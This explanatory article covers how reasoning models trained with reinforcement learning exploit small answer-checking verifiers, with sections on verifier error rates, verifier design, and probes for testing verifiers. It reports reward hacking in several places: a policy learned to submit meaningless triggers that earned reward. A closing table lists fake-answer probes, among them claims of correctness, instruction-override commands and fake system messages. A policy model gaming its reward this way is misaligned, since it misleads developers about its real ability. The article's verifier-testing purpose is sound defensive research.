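# How reasoning models learn to exploit small answer-checking models during reinforcement learning

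## What a small answer verifier does in reasoning reinforcement learning

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working at length before answering. Developers produce them largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics and much of science, the program can score an attempt by comparing its final answer with a stored correct one. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The Chinese company DeepSeek popularised it with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper on how it trained the model of the same name.

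The verifier compares the answer from the model in training, called the policy, with a stored correct answer, called the reference answer. Some verifiers are rule-based programs that parse both answers and apply hand-written equivalence rules. Others are language models that read both answers and judge whether they match, and many developers combine the two. These language models tend to be small, with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). In some runs published from 2025 onward, the policy learned to submit answers that had no correct content but that a small verifier accepted, and the policy's real performance fell.

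### One step of training

Each training step starts with a batch of questions and their reference answers. The policy randomly samples a group of responses to each question, and if the question is suitably difficult, some are right and some are wrong. The policy is prompted to put its final answer in a fixed place, usually a LaTeX box for mathematics, and a short program extracts it. The verifier takes the extracted answer and the reference answer, sometimes with the question as well, and returns accept or reject. The response gets a reward of 1 if the verifier accepts its answer and 0 otherwise.

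Most of the runs that bear on small verifiers then use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each response against the others to the same question. For a group of G responses with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of response i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s + \epsilon}$$

A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward r̄, divided by s, the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The tiny constant ε keeps the denominator above zero. The update changes the policy's parameters so that responses with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage become less probable. GRPO limits how far a single step can raise or lower a response's probability, and many runs add a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier copy of the policy. The next step samples from the updated policy.

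When rewards are 0 or 1 and the verifier accepts a share p of the group, the mean reward is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1−p)). Ignoring ε, every accepted response then has an advantage of √((1−p)/p) and every rejected one has −√(p/(1−p)). The rarer acceptance is, the larger the advantage of an accepted response. On a question that the policy cannot solve, a single accepted response among G has an advantage of √(G−1), the largest the formula allows, whether or not its answer is right. If the verifier accepts or rejects the whole group, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update.

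An answer's correctness affects this calculation only through the verifier's verdict. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, notes that GRPO therefore amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong answers.

Model verifiers are small because they have to check so many responses during training. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, which directly compares rule-based and model verifiers, trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on 1,024 questions per step with eight responses to each, or 8,192 responses to check. For this reason, they limited their main comparison of verifiers to models of at most 7 billion parameters. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, used a 72-billion-parameter model to label verifier mistakes after the fact, but judged such a model too slow and expensive to run during training.

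### Two kinds of wrong verdict

A verifier can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). The invented counts below show a verifier's verdicts on 1,000 answers, of which 400 are correct.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 320 | 80 (false negatives) | 400 |
| Answer is wrong | 30 (false positives) | 570 | 600 |

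Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, here 320 of 350, or 0.91. Recall is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, 320 of 400, or 0.80. The false negative rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects, 80 of 400, or 0.20. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, 30 of 600, or 0.05.

A verifier's precision also depends on the policy. If a weaker policy gets only 100 of 1,000 answers right, the same verifier, with unchanged error rates, accepts 80 correct answers and 45 wrong ones, so its precision drops to 0.64. The false positive rate is therefore safer to use when choosing a verifier for a policy that starts out weak, but published evaluations more often give precision and recall.

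### What rule-based checkers get wrong

A rule-based checker normalises the two answers (it strips spaces, say, and rewrites fractions in one form) and then compares them as text, numbers or symbolic expressions. Its typical error is the false negative, because the same mathematical object can be written in many ways. Huang and colleagues give two examples in which the rules rejected a correct answer. In the first, the question asks for an angle, the reference answer is π/4, and the policy answers 45°. In the second, the question asks at how many points the diagonals of an n-sided polygon intersect inside it. The reference answer is the binomial coefficient C(n,4), and the policy gives the expanded product n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24. Adding more rules helps only so far, because whether two answers are equivalent can depend on the question, as it does in the angle example.

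To measure how often this happens, Huang and colleagues ran three widely used checkers on answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, using the large model GPT-4o to label which answers were correct. GPT-4o's labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000. On four mathematics datasets, precision was 0.99 or higher. Recall was 0.92 to 0.95 on MATH, an older collection of competition problems. On Skywork-OR1, a harder training set, it was 0.78 for the checker that ships with the VERL training library, 0.86 for the Qwen team's checker and 0.88 for Hugging Face's Math-Verify. On WebInstruct-Verified, which covers general science, recall was 0.35, 0.58 and 0.47, respectively, so the VERL checker, which mostly matches strings, rejected about two of every three correct answers. Recall was also lower on answers from stronger reasoning models than on those from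 weaker ones, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the harder questions that only the stronger models solve.

Xu and colleagues collected 226,000 responses that a common rule-based checker had marked wrong and asked two language models to judge them again. Both models agreed that 38.5% of the responses were correct, and the researchers counted these as false negatives. They checked 200 of these by hand and found one mistake. The 38.5% is a share of rejections, not a false negative rate; the comparable figure in the invented table is 80 of 650, or 12%. The most common cause of these false negatives was ordinary language in one of the two answers being compared, followed by formatting and by notation, such as an interval in one answer and an inequality in the other.

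Answer checking becomes less reliable when the answers are more complex. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) built training questions whose answers are equations, sets, matrices or piecewise functions, and found Math-Verify "surprisingly fragile" on them. People judged 168 cases in which Math-Verify and OpenAI's model o3 disagreed, and found o3 right in 94% of them. That figure doesn't show how often the two disagree.

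Part of this problem is easy to fix. Gupta and Joshi highlight a September 2026 audit, *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026), which tested four checker configurations without using any model's output. The audit rewrote about 5,000 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, so any rejection is a certain false negative. Acceptance rates ranged from 53.8% for Math-Verify restricted to plain expressions to 95.2% for a plain string normaliser, so more sophisticated checkers did not always do better. Two configurations of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs of original and rewritten answers. In Math-Verify's default LaTeX configuration, whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the failures within the checker's declared scope, and adding a full stop after an expression could be enough to make it reject an answer it had accepted.

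These percentages are far worse than the recall of 0.95 that Huang and colleagues report for Math-Verify on MATH. Both results can be correct, because real policies do not produce Xin's rewrites in equal proportions. Xin ran no training either. Still, a change of settings or a line of clean-up code might recover some of the lost answers, so it makes sense to measure how many before adding a language model to recover them.

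Xin also found a false positive in a rule-based checker. One configuration, a reference cascade that tries text, then numbers, then symbols, allowed a relative error of 0.01%. It therefore accepted 10,001 for 10,000, along with every other off-by-one answer it judged when the reference answer was at least that large. This is a defect, but a poor shortcut for a policy, whose answer would still have to be within 0.01% of the correct number.

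### Rules first, then a model

When a rule-based checker wrongly rejects the only correct response in a GRPO group, every response in the group gets zero reward and the question contributes nothing to the update. Early in one of Xu and colleagues' runs, the rule-based checker found no correct response for 50% of the questions, compared with 35% according to their language-model labels. These false negatives affect hard questions most, because few of the responses to them are correct. Developers therefore add a model verifier, which can work out that 45° equals π/4 without a rule for it.

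The usual arrangement is a hybrid verifier, which checks each answer with rules first and runs the model verifier only if the rules reject it. The model's verdict is then final. This saves computation and prevents a small model from wrongly rejecting answers the rules have accepted. In Huang and colleagues' tests, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model used alone accepted only 72% to 78% of correct mathematics answers, because it tended to overthink simple cases.

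As logic, the hybrid is an "or": an answer earns the reward if the rules accept it or the model does. The effect on the two kinds of error is lopsided. A false negative survives only if both parts reject the correct answer, so

FNR(hybrid) = FNR(rules) × (share of the rules' false negatives that the model also rejects).

The hybrid accepts an answer if either the rules or the model would accept it. It can therefore never have more false negatives than the rules alone, and it has fewer whenever the model accepts a correct answer that the rules rejected. But it also rewards every wrong answer that the model would accept, because any answer the rules reject goes to the model. Since the rules have hardly any false positives of their own, the hybrid's false positive rate is close to the model's. The rules offer no protection against meaningless answers. They correctly reject a lone bracket, for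 example, and so send it to the model.

Huang and colleagues' figures fit this account. On DeepScaleR, another mathematics training set, Math-Verify alone missed 6.5% of correct answers. The 1.5-billion-parameter model checked the answers that Math-Verify had rejected and recovered half of the correct ones, which lowered the hybrid's miss rate to 3.2%. However, about three in ten of the answers the model accepted were wrong (a precision of 0.70). The hybrid's overall precision was 0.986 only because most of its acceptances came from the rules, which were rarely wrong. Even so, training with the hybrid produced a better policy than training with the rules alone, by 2.3 points on average over six mathematics benchmarks.

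DeepSeek had weighed the same trade-off and kept to rules for reasoning tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that neural reward models are "susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning", and that retraining them takes a lot of computation and complicates the pipeline. The passage gives no experiment with a small model that compares an answer with a reference. The hacking documented in the paper involved a preference model, which scores how helpful a reply is without a reference answer, so the warning applies to answer verifiers by analogy. Other developers split the work by type of question. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using rules wherever they can determine whether an answer is correct, and a reward model for free-form reference answers. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a 72-billion-parameter judge that scores responses against a reference,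 which avoids the false negatives of pure rules, alongside rule-based rewards that guard against hacking. Similar caution appears in *StudyBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a physics benchmark that scores leaderboard answers with rules followed by a language model, but gives reinforcement learning methods only the rules.

### What counts as exploitation

False positives need not mislead a policy if the verifier's errors are random and don't depend on what the answer looks like. With the rates in the invented table, a wrong answer then earns 0.05 on average and a correct one 0.80. Subtracting the group mean lowers both rewards equally, so the gap of 0.75 (one minus the sum of the two error rates) still favours correct answers. In most of the studies that Gupta and Joshi review, such errors slow learning, though they can also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed.

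Other errors depend on a pattern in the answer that the policy can reproduce. In terms that Gupta and Joshi take from earlier work, such an error is systematic, and a systematic false positive is exploitable when the policy can produce the pattern often enough for training to reinforce it. The pattern is called a trigger. In Huang and colleagues' case, the triggers were a single character, such as an opening bracket, or a long run of meaningless text. Once the verifier accepts a sampled response containing a trigger, the advantage formula counts the response as a success, the update makes it more probable, and the next batch contains more responses like it. The false positive rate measured before training then no longer describes the verifier, because the policy has changed the mix of wrong answers.

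Exploitation, or reward hacking, means this learned use of triggers to collect reward without solving the problem. Adapting the format of an answer to a strict checker is not exploitation, because the answer can still be correct. In one experiment in the survey, for example, policies trained with a checker that rejected English answers learned to answer in Chinese.

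## Choosing and building a compact verifier

A developer who wants a model verifier can use an ordinary small model unchanged, download one already fine-tuned to check answers, or fine-tune their own. The published verifiers described here, all from 2025, differ mostly in their training data, whether they write out reasoning before the verdict, and how much text they receive.

### A recipe for a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier

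Huang and colleagues made R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, the verifier that their policy later learned to exploit, by fine-tuning DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. DeepSeek had trained this small Qwen model on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. The researchers wanted to curb the small model's overthinking and make its reasoning shorter and more focused.

1. They drew 1,000 questions from DeepScaleR, none of which appeared in their evaluation set.
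2. A 32-billion-parameter model from the same distilled series wrote eight responses to each question, or 8,000 in all.
3. GPT-4o compared each response with the reference answer and labelled it correct or incorrect.
4. The 1.5-billion-parameter model then judged the responses itself, with eight sampled verdicts each, reasoning included. That makes up to 64,000 verdicts. (The paper does not say outright that the eight are per response, but eight per question would give fewer verdicts than survived the next step.)
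5. The researchers threw out every verdict that disagreed with GPT-4o's label, along with duplicates. About 20,000 remained.
6. They fine-tuned all of the model's parameters on these examples for three epochs, meaning three passes through the data, at a learning rate of 0.0001.

Researchers call this rejection fine-tuning. GPT-4o supplies only a label and the small model writes the reasoning, which avoids paying for long explanations from a large model. The method has two weaknesses. The filter checks only the verdict, so a muddled argument that happens to reach the right one stays in the training set. The filter also skews the training set towards answers the model could already judge. An answer it judged wrongly all eight times contributes no examples, while one it always judged correctly can contribute up to eight.

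The 20,000 examples therefore rest on at most 8,000 labelled answers to 1,000 questions, all from one dataset and one response-writing model. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used 160,000 labelled examples for Multi-sub RM, a 7-billion-parameter verifier. That is eight times as many, and the gap in separately labelled answers is probably wider. Every answer in Huang and colleagues' set also came from a capable model trying to solve the question, and no step in the recipe adds blank or meaningless answers for the verifier to reject. More data of the same kind would not fill this gap.

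### Verifiers that other groups have released

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *General-Reasoner*, built a verifier called general-verifier largely as a by-product of filtering a question set. They collected questions from educational websites and had Gemini-2.0-Flash write eight solutions to each. To remove questions that were too easy or unanswerable, they dropped any for which all eight solutions were right or all eight were wrong, which left the roughly 230,000 questions of WebInstruct-Verified. They then used the solutions, with Gemini's own verdicts on them, to train a verifier based on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. It receives the question, the reference answer and the extracted answer, and writes its reasoning before a final true or false.

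The data cost little extra and covered physics, chemistry and finance as well as mathematics. But Gemini wrote and graded the answers, so the verifier learned from answers in one model's style, while the policies it later scored were Qwen models.

Ma and colleagues also changed the reward function. A response with no extractable answer earns −0.5. An accepted answer earns 1, minus a penalty of 0.05 for each unit of difference in length from the reference, capped at 0.5. They intended the penalty to discourage long outputs, but a long meaningless string that the verifier accepts still earns 0.5, more than a rejected answer. If length is measured in characters and the reference is 0.3, an accepted lone bracket loses only about 0.1. The penalty also lowers the reward for correct answers that are wordier than the reference. In one of the paper's examples, the reference is "30.0 torr, 26.3 torr"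 and the correct answer is a full sentence, which is the kind of answer a model verifier is meant to accept.

TinyV-1.5B, from Xu and colleagues, judges only answers that a rule-based checker has already rejected, and the researchers trained it on such answers. They collected 638,000 examples. Some were real rejections, which they labelled with the two language models they had used to count false negatives (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and xAI's Grok-3-mini). The rest were synthetic. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct rewrote answers in equivalent forms, and language models then checked that the results were still correct. The researchers sampled 159,000 of these examples, half of them correct, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on them for two epochs to output only "True" or "False".

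TinyV's prompt is somewhat leading. It first defines a false negative as an essentially correct answer marked wrong because of minor discrepancies, then asks whether the given answer is correct "despite appearing different from the ground truth". It doesn't mention empty or nonsensical answers.

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, built a verifier for scoring benchmarks rather than for rewarding models during training, so it had to handle many models and many ways of stating an answer. They had 19 models answer questions from 24 datasets, using eight styles of prompt, and drew the training set from 15 of the models and 17 of the datasets. The questions were multiple choice, mathematics, short answer or classification. GPT-4o labelled every response twice, with different prompts, and people then checked the harder mathematics problems and the cases where the two labels disagreed.

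The researchers enlarged the set with rewritten versions. They turned option letters into numerals, added or removed irrelevant options, wrote three to five equivalent forms of each mathematical reference answer, and rephrased the sentence that states the final answer using more than 1,000 patterns. This produced 43,204 training examples, about twice as many as Huang and colleagues had and far more varied. They then trained fourteen models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, for one epoch each with QLoRA, a low-resource form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to a compressed copy of the model. The 0.5-billion and 3-billion versions matter most for reinforcement learning. The main results in the xVerify paper are for the 3-billion version labelled 3B-Ib, while Huang and colleagues trained a policy with a different 3-billion version, 3B-Ia.

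*CompassVerifier* (2025) presents a series of verifiers designed both to score benchmarks and to supply the reward during training. It mainly criticizes the earlier practice of writing prompts for a general model case by case. The resulting judge, it argues, becomes unreliable when the output format changes. The paper also presents VerifierBench, a benchmark for testing verifiers across domains.

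| Verifier | Base model | Training examples | Who labelled them | Output | What it receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | About 20,000 verdicts on answers to 1,000 questions | GPT-4o | Reasoning, then 1 or 0 | Question, reference, extracted answer |
| general-verifier | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Gemini's answers to web questions in many subjects | Gemini 2.0 | Reasoning, then true or false | Question, reference, extracted answer |
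| TinyV-1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 159,000, half of them correct | Language models, including Qwen2.5-72B and Grok-3-mini | True or false | Question, reference, extracted answer |
| xVerify (0.5B and 3B, among others) | Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and other families | 43,204 | GPT-4o twice, people for disagreements and harder mathematics | Verdict only | Question, reference, whole response |

### Reasoning first, or verdict only

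Huang and colleagues call a verifier generative if it writes out reasoning before its verdict and discriminative if it outputs only the verdict. By this definition, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B and general-verifier are generative, and xVerify and TinyV are discriminative. But *Generative Verifiers* (2024) calls both designs generative, because in both a language model produces the verdict as its next word.

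Reasoning can help a verifier because some equivalences take calculation. To decide whether a binomial coefficient equals an expanded product, for example, the verifier can write out the algebra. *Generative Verifiers* found that reasoning made a verifier better at picking out correct solutions, particularly when it reasoned several times and took a majority vote. However, those verifiers had to judge solutions without a reference answer. Comparing two short answers is usually much easier, so reasoning may help less.

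Xu and colleagues' experiment is more directly relevant. They trained a second version of their verifier, TinyV-Think, which writes an analysis before its label. Policies trained with the two versions performed about equally well, but the run with TinyV-Think took 53.73 hours, compared with 18.71 for TinyV. This is a single comparison, using one 7-billion-parameter policy and only mathematics problems. Even so, it is a reason to prefer the version without the analysis unless there is evidence that the analysis improves training.

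Reasoning can also make a verifier's verdict less stable. In their accuracy tests, Huang and colleagues ran most verifiers deterministically. They sampled at a temperature of 0.6 from those distilled from DeepSeek-R1, including their own, because these models tend to repeat themselves when run deterministically. With sampling, the verifier can reward an answer in one response and reject the same answer in another.

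Huang and colleagues also argue that a verifier is harder to exploit if it goes straight to "correct" or "incorrect", because a cleverly worded answer can steer any reasoning the verifier writes before its verdict. Their probes and one training run with xVerify-3B-Ia are consistent with this. But xVerify differs from R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B in its size, its training data and the text it was trained to read, as well as in its form of output, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasoning. TinyV and TinyV-Think would be a much better pair for that test, but Xu and colleagues compared them on training time and the resulting policy's accuracy, not on resistance to triggers.

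For a reward model I would expect verdict-only to be the better default, mainly on cost, with the security argument as a plausible bonus.

### Extracted answer or whole response

Three of the four verifiers in the table receive only the text that a program extracts from the answer box. This keeps the input short, and nothing the policy writes in its working can reach the verifier. However, these verifiers depend on the extraction step. TinyV, for instance, uses the rule-based checker's extractor, so it never receives a correct answer written outside the box.

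xVerify works from the whole response. Chen and colleagues chose this because reasoning models revise themselves, mention several candidate answers and do not always put the last one where a pattern-matching program would find it. That is a real problem for someone scoring other people's models. It is a smaller problem in reinforcement learning, where the developer sets the prompt and the policy soon learns to use the box, since a response without one earns nothing.

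Whole responses also take more computation to process. Ma and colleagues' policies averaged about 1,000 tokens per response by the end of training (a token is a word or part of a word), and Huang and colleagues allowed up to 8,192, while a final answer usually takes a few dozen at most. A verifier that reads the whole response also gives the policy far more text with which to influence the verdict, so the extracted answer looks like the safer choice for training.

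### With the question or without it

A verifier can judge some answers only if it sees the question. In one example from Xu and colleagues, the question is which clock shows the correct time more often, one that is a minute slow or one that has stopped. The reference is a full sentence about the stopped clock, and the policy's answer is the single word "stopped". In multiple-choice questions, the reference may be a letter and the answer the text of the option, and a verifier cannot match the two without the question.

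A small verifier that is given the question may start solving it. To reduce overthinking, Huang and colleagues left the question out when they tested untuned models, but they included it for the fine-tuned ones. Including the question gives the policy no new means of attack, because it comes from the dataset and the policy cannot alter it.

The two prompts differ in more than whether they include the question. The prompt without the question instructs the model to reject an answer that is "nonsensical (e.g., a random string)". R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B received the other prompt, which has no such instruction. It instructs the verifier to review the question, compare the answers, explain step by step whether they mean the same, and output 1 or 0. It also lacks a line, included for GPT-4o, about not needing to answer the question itself. If the fine-tuned verifier accepts more nonsense than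 the untuned one, the missing instruction to reject nonsense could be part of the reason, along with the fine-tuning. Adding both lines takes almost no effort, and anyone who reuses the prompt should probably do so before training.

### Alone or after the rules

Ma and colleagues replaced the rules with their verifier. Xu and colleagues used the hybrid arrangement, as did Huang and colleagues. It may save less computation than expected, because the verifier must still judge every response that ends up with no reward. In Huang and colleagues' run with xVerify-3B-Ia, the average training reward rose from 0.43 at step 50 to 0.56 at step 550. With 8,192 responses per step, the verifier must have judged at least 4,600 responses at step 50 and 3,600 at step 550.

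The hybrid also changes the mix of answers that the model judges. The rules have already accepted most of the correct answers, so the rest are mainly wrong. Huang and colleagues report the precision of a verifier that guesses at random, which equals the share of correct answers in what it judges. After Math-Verify had accepted what it could, that share was about 24% on MATH, 18% on two other datasets and only 7% on DeepScaleR.

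With the error rates in the invented table earlier, a verifier's precision would be 0.94 on a test set where half the answers are correct, but only about 0.55 on one where 7% are. Half the answers in TinyV's training set were correct, and a verifier trained on such a set may also learn to expect that proportion. Someone building a verifier for a hybrid should therefore collect the answers that the rules reject in an actual run, and keep at least a test set with the same proportion of correct answers.

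### What a verifier adds to the cost of training

Using a large commercial model for every verdict is expensive. Chen and colleagues spent $13.09 to have GPT-4o judge their test set of 6,122 responses, and $20.15 when it reasoned first. At the cheaper rate, having GPT-4o judge all 8,192 responses in one of Huang and colleagues' training steps would cost about $17.50, and 500 steps would cost close to $9,000. These training estimates are rough because prices and response lengths vary.

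A compact verifier adds computing time. Xu and colleagues report that TinyV increased the average time per step by about 6%. Huang and colleagues report that training took 25.7% longer for their hybrid with the untuned 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. Their runs took around three days on 32 Nvidia H100 processors, so the verifier accounted for roughly 15 to 19 hours of each.

The difference between 6% and 25.7% fits the difference in output, since TinyV writes one word and the other model writes a chain of reasoning. But the two set-ups differ in many other ways, and the overhead of reasoning can vary widely. If TinyV's 6% holds for the 18.71-hour run, training with the rules alone would have taken about 17.7 hours, and TinyV-Think roughly tripled that. Huang and colleagues had a much smaller overhead with a reasoning verifier of the same size. Their policy could write longer responses,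 which reduces the verifier's share of the work, and they also put effort into sharing the hardware.

A verifier that shares processors with the policy takes up some of their memory. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) lists the burden of keeping a verifier in memory among its reasons for not using one, and instead trains the policy directly to make the reference answer more probable. Huang and colleagues extended the VERL training library to move the verifier off the processors whenever it is idle. The verifier can also have its own processors or run as a separate server, as Su and colleagues and Ma and colleagues did. This is simpler to set up, but the extra processors sit idle while the policy is updating.

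## Testing a verifier before training: accuracy and the answers that fool it

A developer can test a verifier in two ways before starting a training run that takes days of computing. An accuracy test runs the verifier on ordinary attempts at real questions, already labelled correct or incorrect, and counts its mistakes. A probe gives it deliberately empty or meaningless answers and counts how many it accepts. Both tests take little computing, and they can rank the same verifiers in quite different orders.

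### Accuracy on the answers that rules reject

In a hybrid verifier, the model judges only the answers that the rules have rejected, so Huang and colleagues tested model verifiers on those answers. They reused the labelled answers from their test of the rules on four mathematics datasets, leaving out the ones that Math-Verify had accepted. On average, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B had a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.62, compared with 0.90 and 0.78 for xVerify-3B-Ia and 0.90 and 0.86 for general-verifier. Random guessing had a precision of 0.17.

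Two verifiers with similar precision on a full set of answers can differ widely once the easy answers are removed. On all of the DeepScaleR answers, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B had a precision of 0.977 and general-verifier had 0.991. On the answers that Math-Verify had rejected, their precision was 0.69 and 0.90. A test on a general mix of answers mostly measures performance on cases that rule-based checking would have settled without a model.

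Fine-tuning seems to have helped. The untuned model behind R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B averaged 0.68 for precision and 0.49 for recall. Some of the gain may come from the prompt, because the fine-tuned verifiers saw the question in this test and the untuned ones did not. The gain varied by dataset. On Skywork-OR1, precision rose from 0.52 to 0.66 and recall from 0.33 to 0.53. On DeepScaleR, which supplied the training questions, recall rose from 0.50 to 0.58 and precision did not improve. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a larger untuned model, averaged 0.84 for precision, well above the smaller untuned model, but its average recall was only slightly higher, at 0.51.

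For exploitation, the most relevant number is the false positive rate, and one can work it out from these figures. If P is precision, R is recall and π is the share of correct answers in the test set, the false positive rate is

$$F = R \cdot \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \cdot \frac{1-P}{P}$$

On DeepScaleR, about 7% of the rejected answers were correct. The formula then gives rough estimates of 2.0% for R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, 1.6% for its untuned base, 0.9% for xVerify-3B-Ia and 0.7% for general-verifier. A random guesser should accept half of the correct answers, but on DeepScaleR it accepted only 30%. This suggests that the test contained few correct answers and that their true share of the rejected answers may be somewhat above 7%. Even so, all four verifiers rejected nearly every wrong answer that came from a real attempt at the question.

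### Why general-verifier scores well in one study and badly in another

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is a human-labelled benchmark for verifiers that compare an answer with a reference. It covers numbers, expressions, multiple-choice options and short text. Its harder part, VerifyBench-Hard, consists of cases on which several language models disagreed. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that general-verifier's accuracy was 67.65% on the main set and 50.20% on the hard one, while an untuned Qwen2.5 model of the same size scored 83.95% and 67.70%. Multi-sub RM, the 7-billion-parameter verifier from *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, scored 95.00% and 82.50%.

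The studies' different measures cannot explain the gap. Huang and colleagues' averages imply that general-verifier accepted 86% of correct answers and rejected about 98% of wrong ones, so its accuracy on any mixture of the two would lie between 86% and 98%. To score 67.65%, it must have made errors at very different rates, so something about the answers or the way it received them must have differed.

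The likeliest cause is that general-verifier was tested on a different kind of text from the short extracted answers Ma and colleagues trained it on. This would be the case if the VerifyBench test used whole solutions, as Zhao and colleagues did when they measured each verifier's agreement with GPT-4o. On those solutions, written by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, general-verifier had a Cohen's kappa of 0.72 and Multi-sub RM 0.91, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Missing verdicts are not the reason, because Zhao and colleagues could read a verdict from 99.8% of general-verifier's outputs. The subject matter may also have contributed, since Huang and colleagues' averages cover only mathematics.

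A second, unrelated benchmark, also named *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), adds some support. It contains 3,989 university-level and competition questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. The reasoning model QwQ-32B answered them, and people labelled 45% of the answers as correct. When verifiers received the whole response and could write up to about 4,000 tokens, general-verifier had 79.0% accuracy and 93.0% recall, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B had 81.9% and 86.4%, and xVerify-3B-Ia had 89.4% and 85.4%.

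By those figures, general-verifier accepted roughly a third of the wrong answers, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B a little over a fifth and xVerify-3B-Ia about 7%. All three rates are many times higher than those for DeepScaleR above. The whole responses averaged 4,553 tokens and often included false starts and self-corrections, which xVerify had been trained to handle. Li and colleagues also gave every verifier xVerify's prompt, which put the others at a disadvantage. When they supplied only the extracted answer, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B's recall rose from 86.4% to 94.0%.

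The results also varied by subject. General-verifier was 94.3% accurate in physics and 68.8% accurate in mathematics. Even xVerify-3B-Ia accepted only 57% of correct mathematics answers, compared with 96% in chemistry.

When Li and colleagues limited the output to eight tokens, general-verifier and R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B returned no valid verdict on whole responses, because both write out their reasoning first. If a training pipeline treats a missing verdict as a rejection, such a verifier would have a false positive rate and a recall of zero. An accuracy test should therefore count missing verdicts separately.

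Published scores on the same benchmark can differ. Yan and colleagues reported a best accuracy of 72.4% on VerifyBench-Hard, but Zhao and colleagues measured higher scores for both OpenAI's o1 (88.8%) and an untuned 3-billion-parameter Qwen model (75.2%). Zhao and colleagues may have used another version of the data or a different prompt. Published accuracy is therefore a weak basis for choosing a verifier, and it is safer to rerun the test with the prompt, answer extraction and output limit that the training run will use.

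A custom test set can be small. To compare Math-Verify with o3, Aggarwal and colleagues had people label only 200 answers on which the two disagreed, 100 that only Math-Verify accepted and 100 that only o3 accepted. They kept the 168 on which both human labels matched. Labelling only disagreements puts all the effort into answers that can show which judge is more accurate.

The result also qualifies the idea that rules almost never accept a wrong answer. People judged 93 of the 168 answers wrong, and o3 made only ten mistakes, so Math-Verify must have accepted at least 83 of the wrong ones. The sample was deliberately chosen to include such cases, so it doesn't show how common they are. But the questions called for equations, sets, matrices and similar objects, and the near-perfect precision of rules on short mathematics answers may not carry over to them.

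### Thirteen kinds of empty answer

Labeling ordinary answers requires some judgment. For instance, Gupta and Joshi note that a correct answer reached through flawed steps counts as a false positive if the designer wants to reward valid reasoning. This difficulty rarely arises with probes, because the verifier should always reject a bracket or a string of random characters.

Huang and colleagues tested each verifier with 13 types of fake answer, including the two triggers that their policy had found. For each of 471 DeepScaleR problems, they picked one fake answer of each type at random and gave it to the verifier with the problem and the reference answer, for a total of 6,123 fake answers per verifier. The table gives the percentage that each verifier accepted. "Untuned base" is the model from which they made R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B.

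| Content of the fake answer | Untuned base | R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | general-verifier | xVerify-3B-Ia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single punctuation mark or bracket | 23.6 | 29.5 | 5.9 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 random characters | 20.8 | 10.6 | 18.1 | 0.0 |
| One approving word | 9.3 | 11.5 | 6.2 | 0.0 |
| Approving words repeated many times | 8.5 | 5.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| A claim to be correct, citing expertise | 21.7 | 35.0 | 22.1 | 0.2 |
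| A claim to be correct, with an invented justification | 25.5 | 27.6 | 28.5 | 1.1 |
| A command to override the verifier's instructions | 10.0 | 23.4 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| An imitation of a system message | 1.7 | 32.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| A ready-made verdict | 5.3 | 16.1 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| A ready-made verdict in LaTeX | 1.3 | 5.9 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| Approval inside HTML or Markdown | 13.6 | 15.5 | 7.2 | 0.6 |
| Text in another language | 4.3 | 6.8 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
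| Lookalike Unicode characters | 13.8 | 24.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| **Average** | **12.3** | **18.8** | **7.7** | **0.4** |

R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B accepted 18.8% of the fake answers, but by the estimate above it accepted only about 2% of wrong answers from real attempts on the same dataset. An accuracy test does not measure this weakness, because its answers come from a model that was trying to solve the problems and would hardly ever submit a lone bracket. General-verifier had the best accuracy of the group and still accepted more than a quarter of the answers that came with an invented justification.

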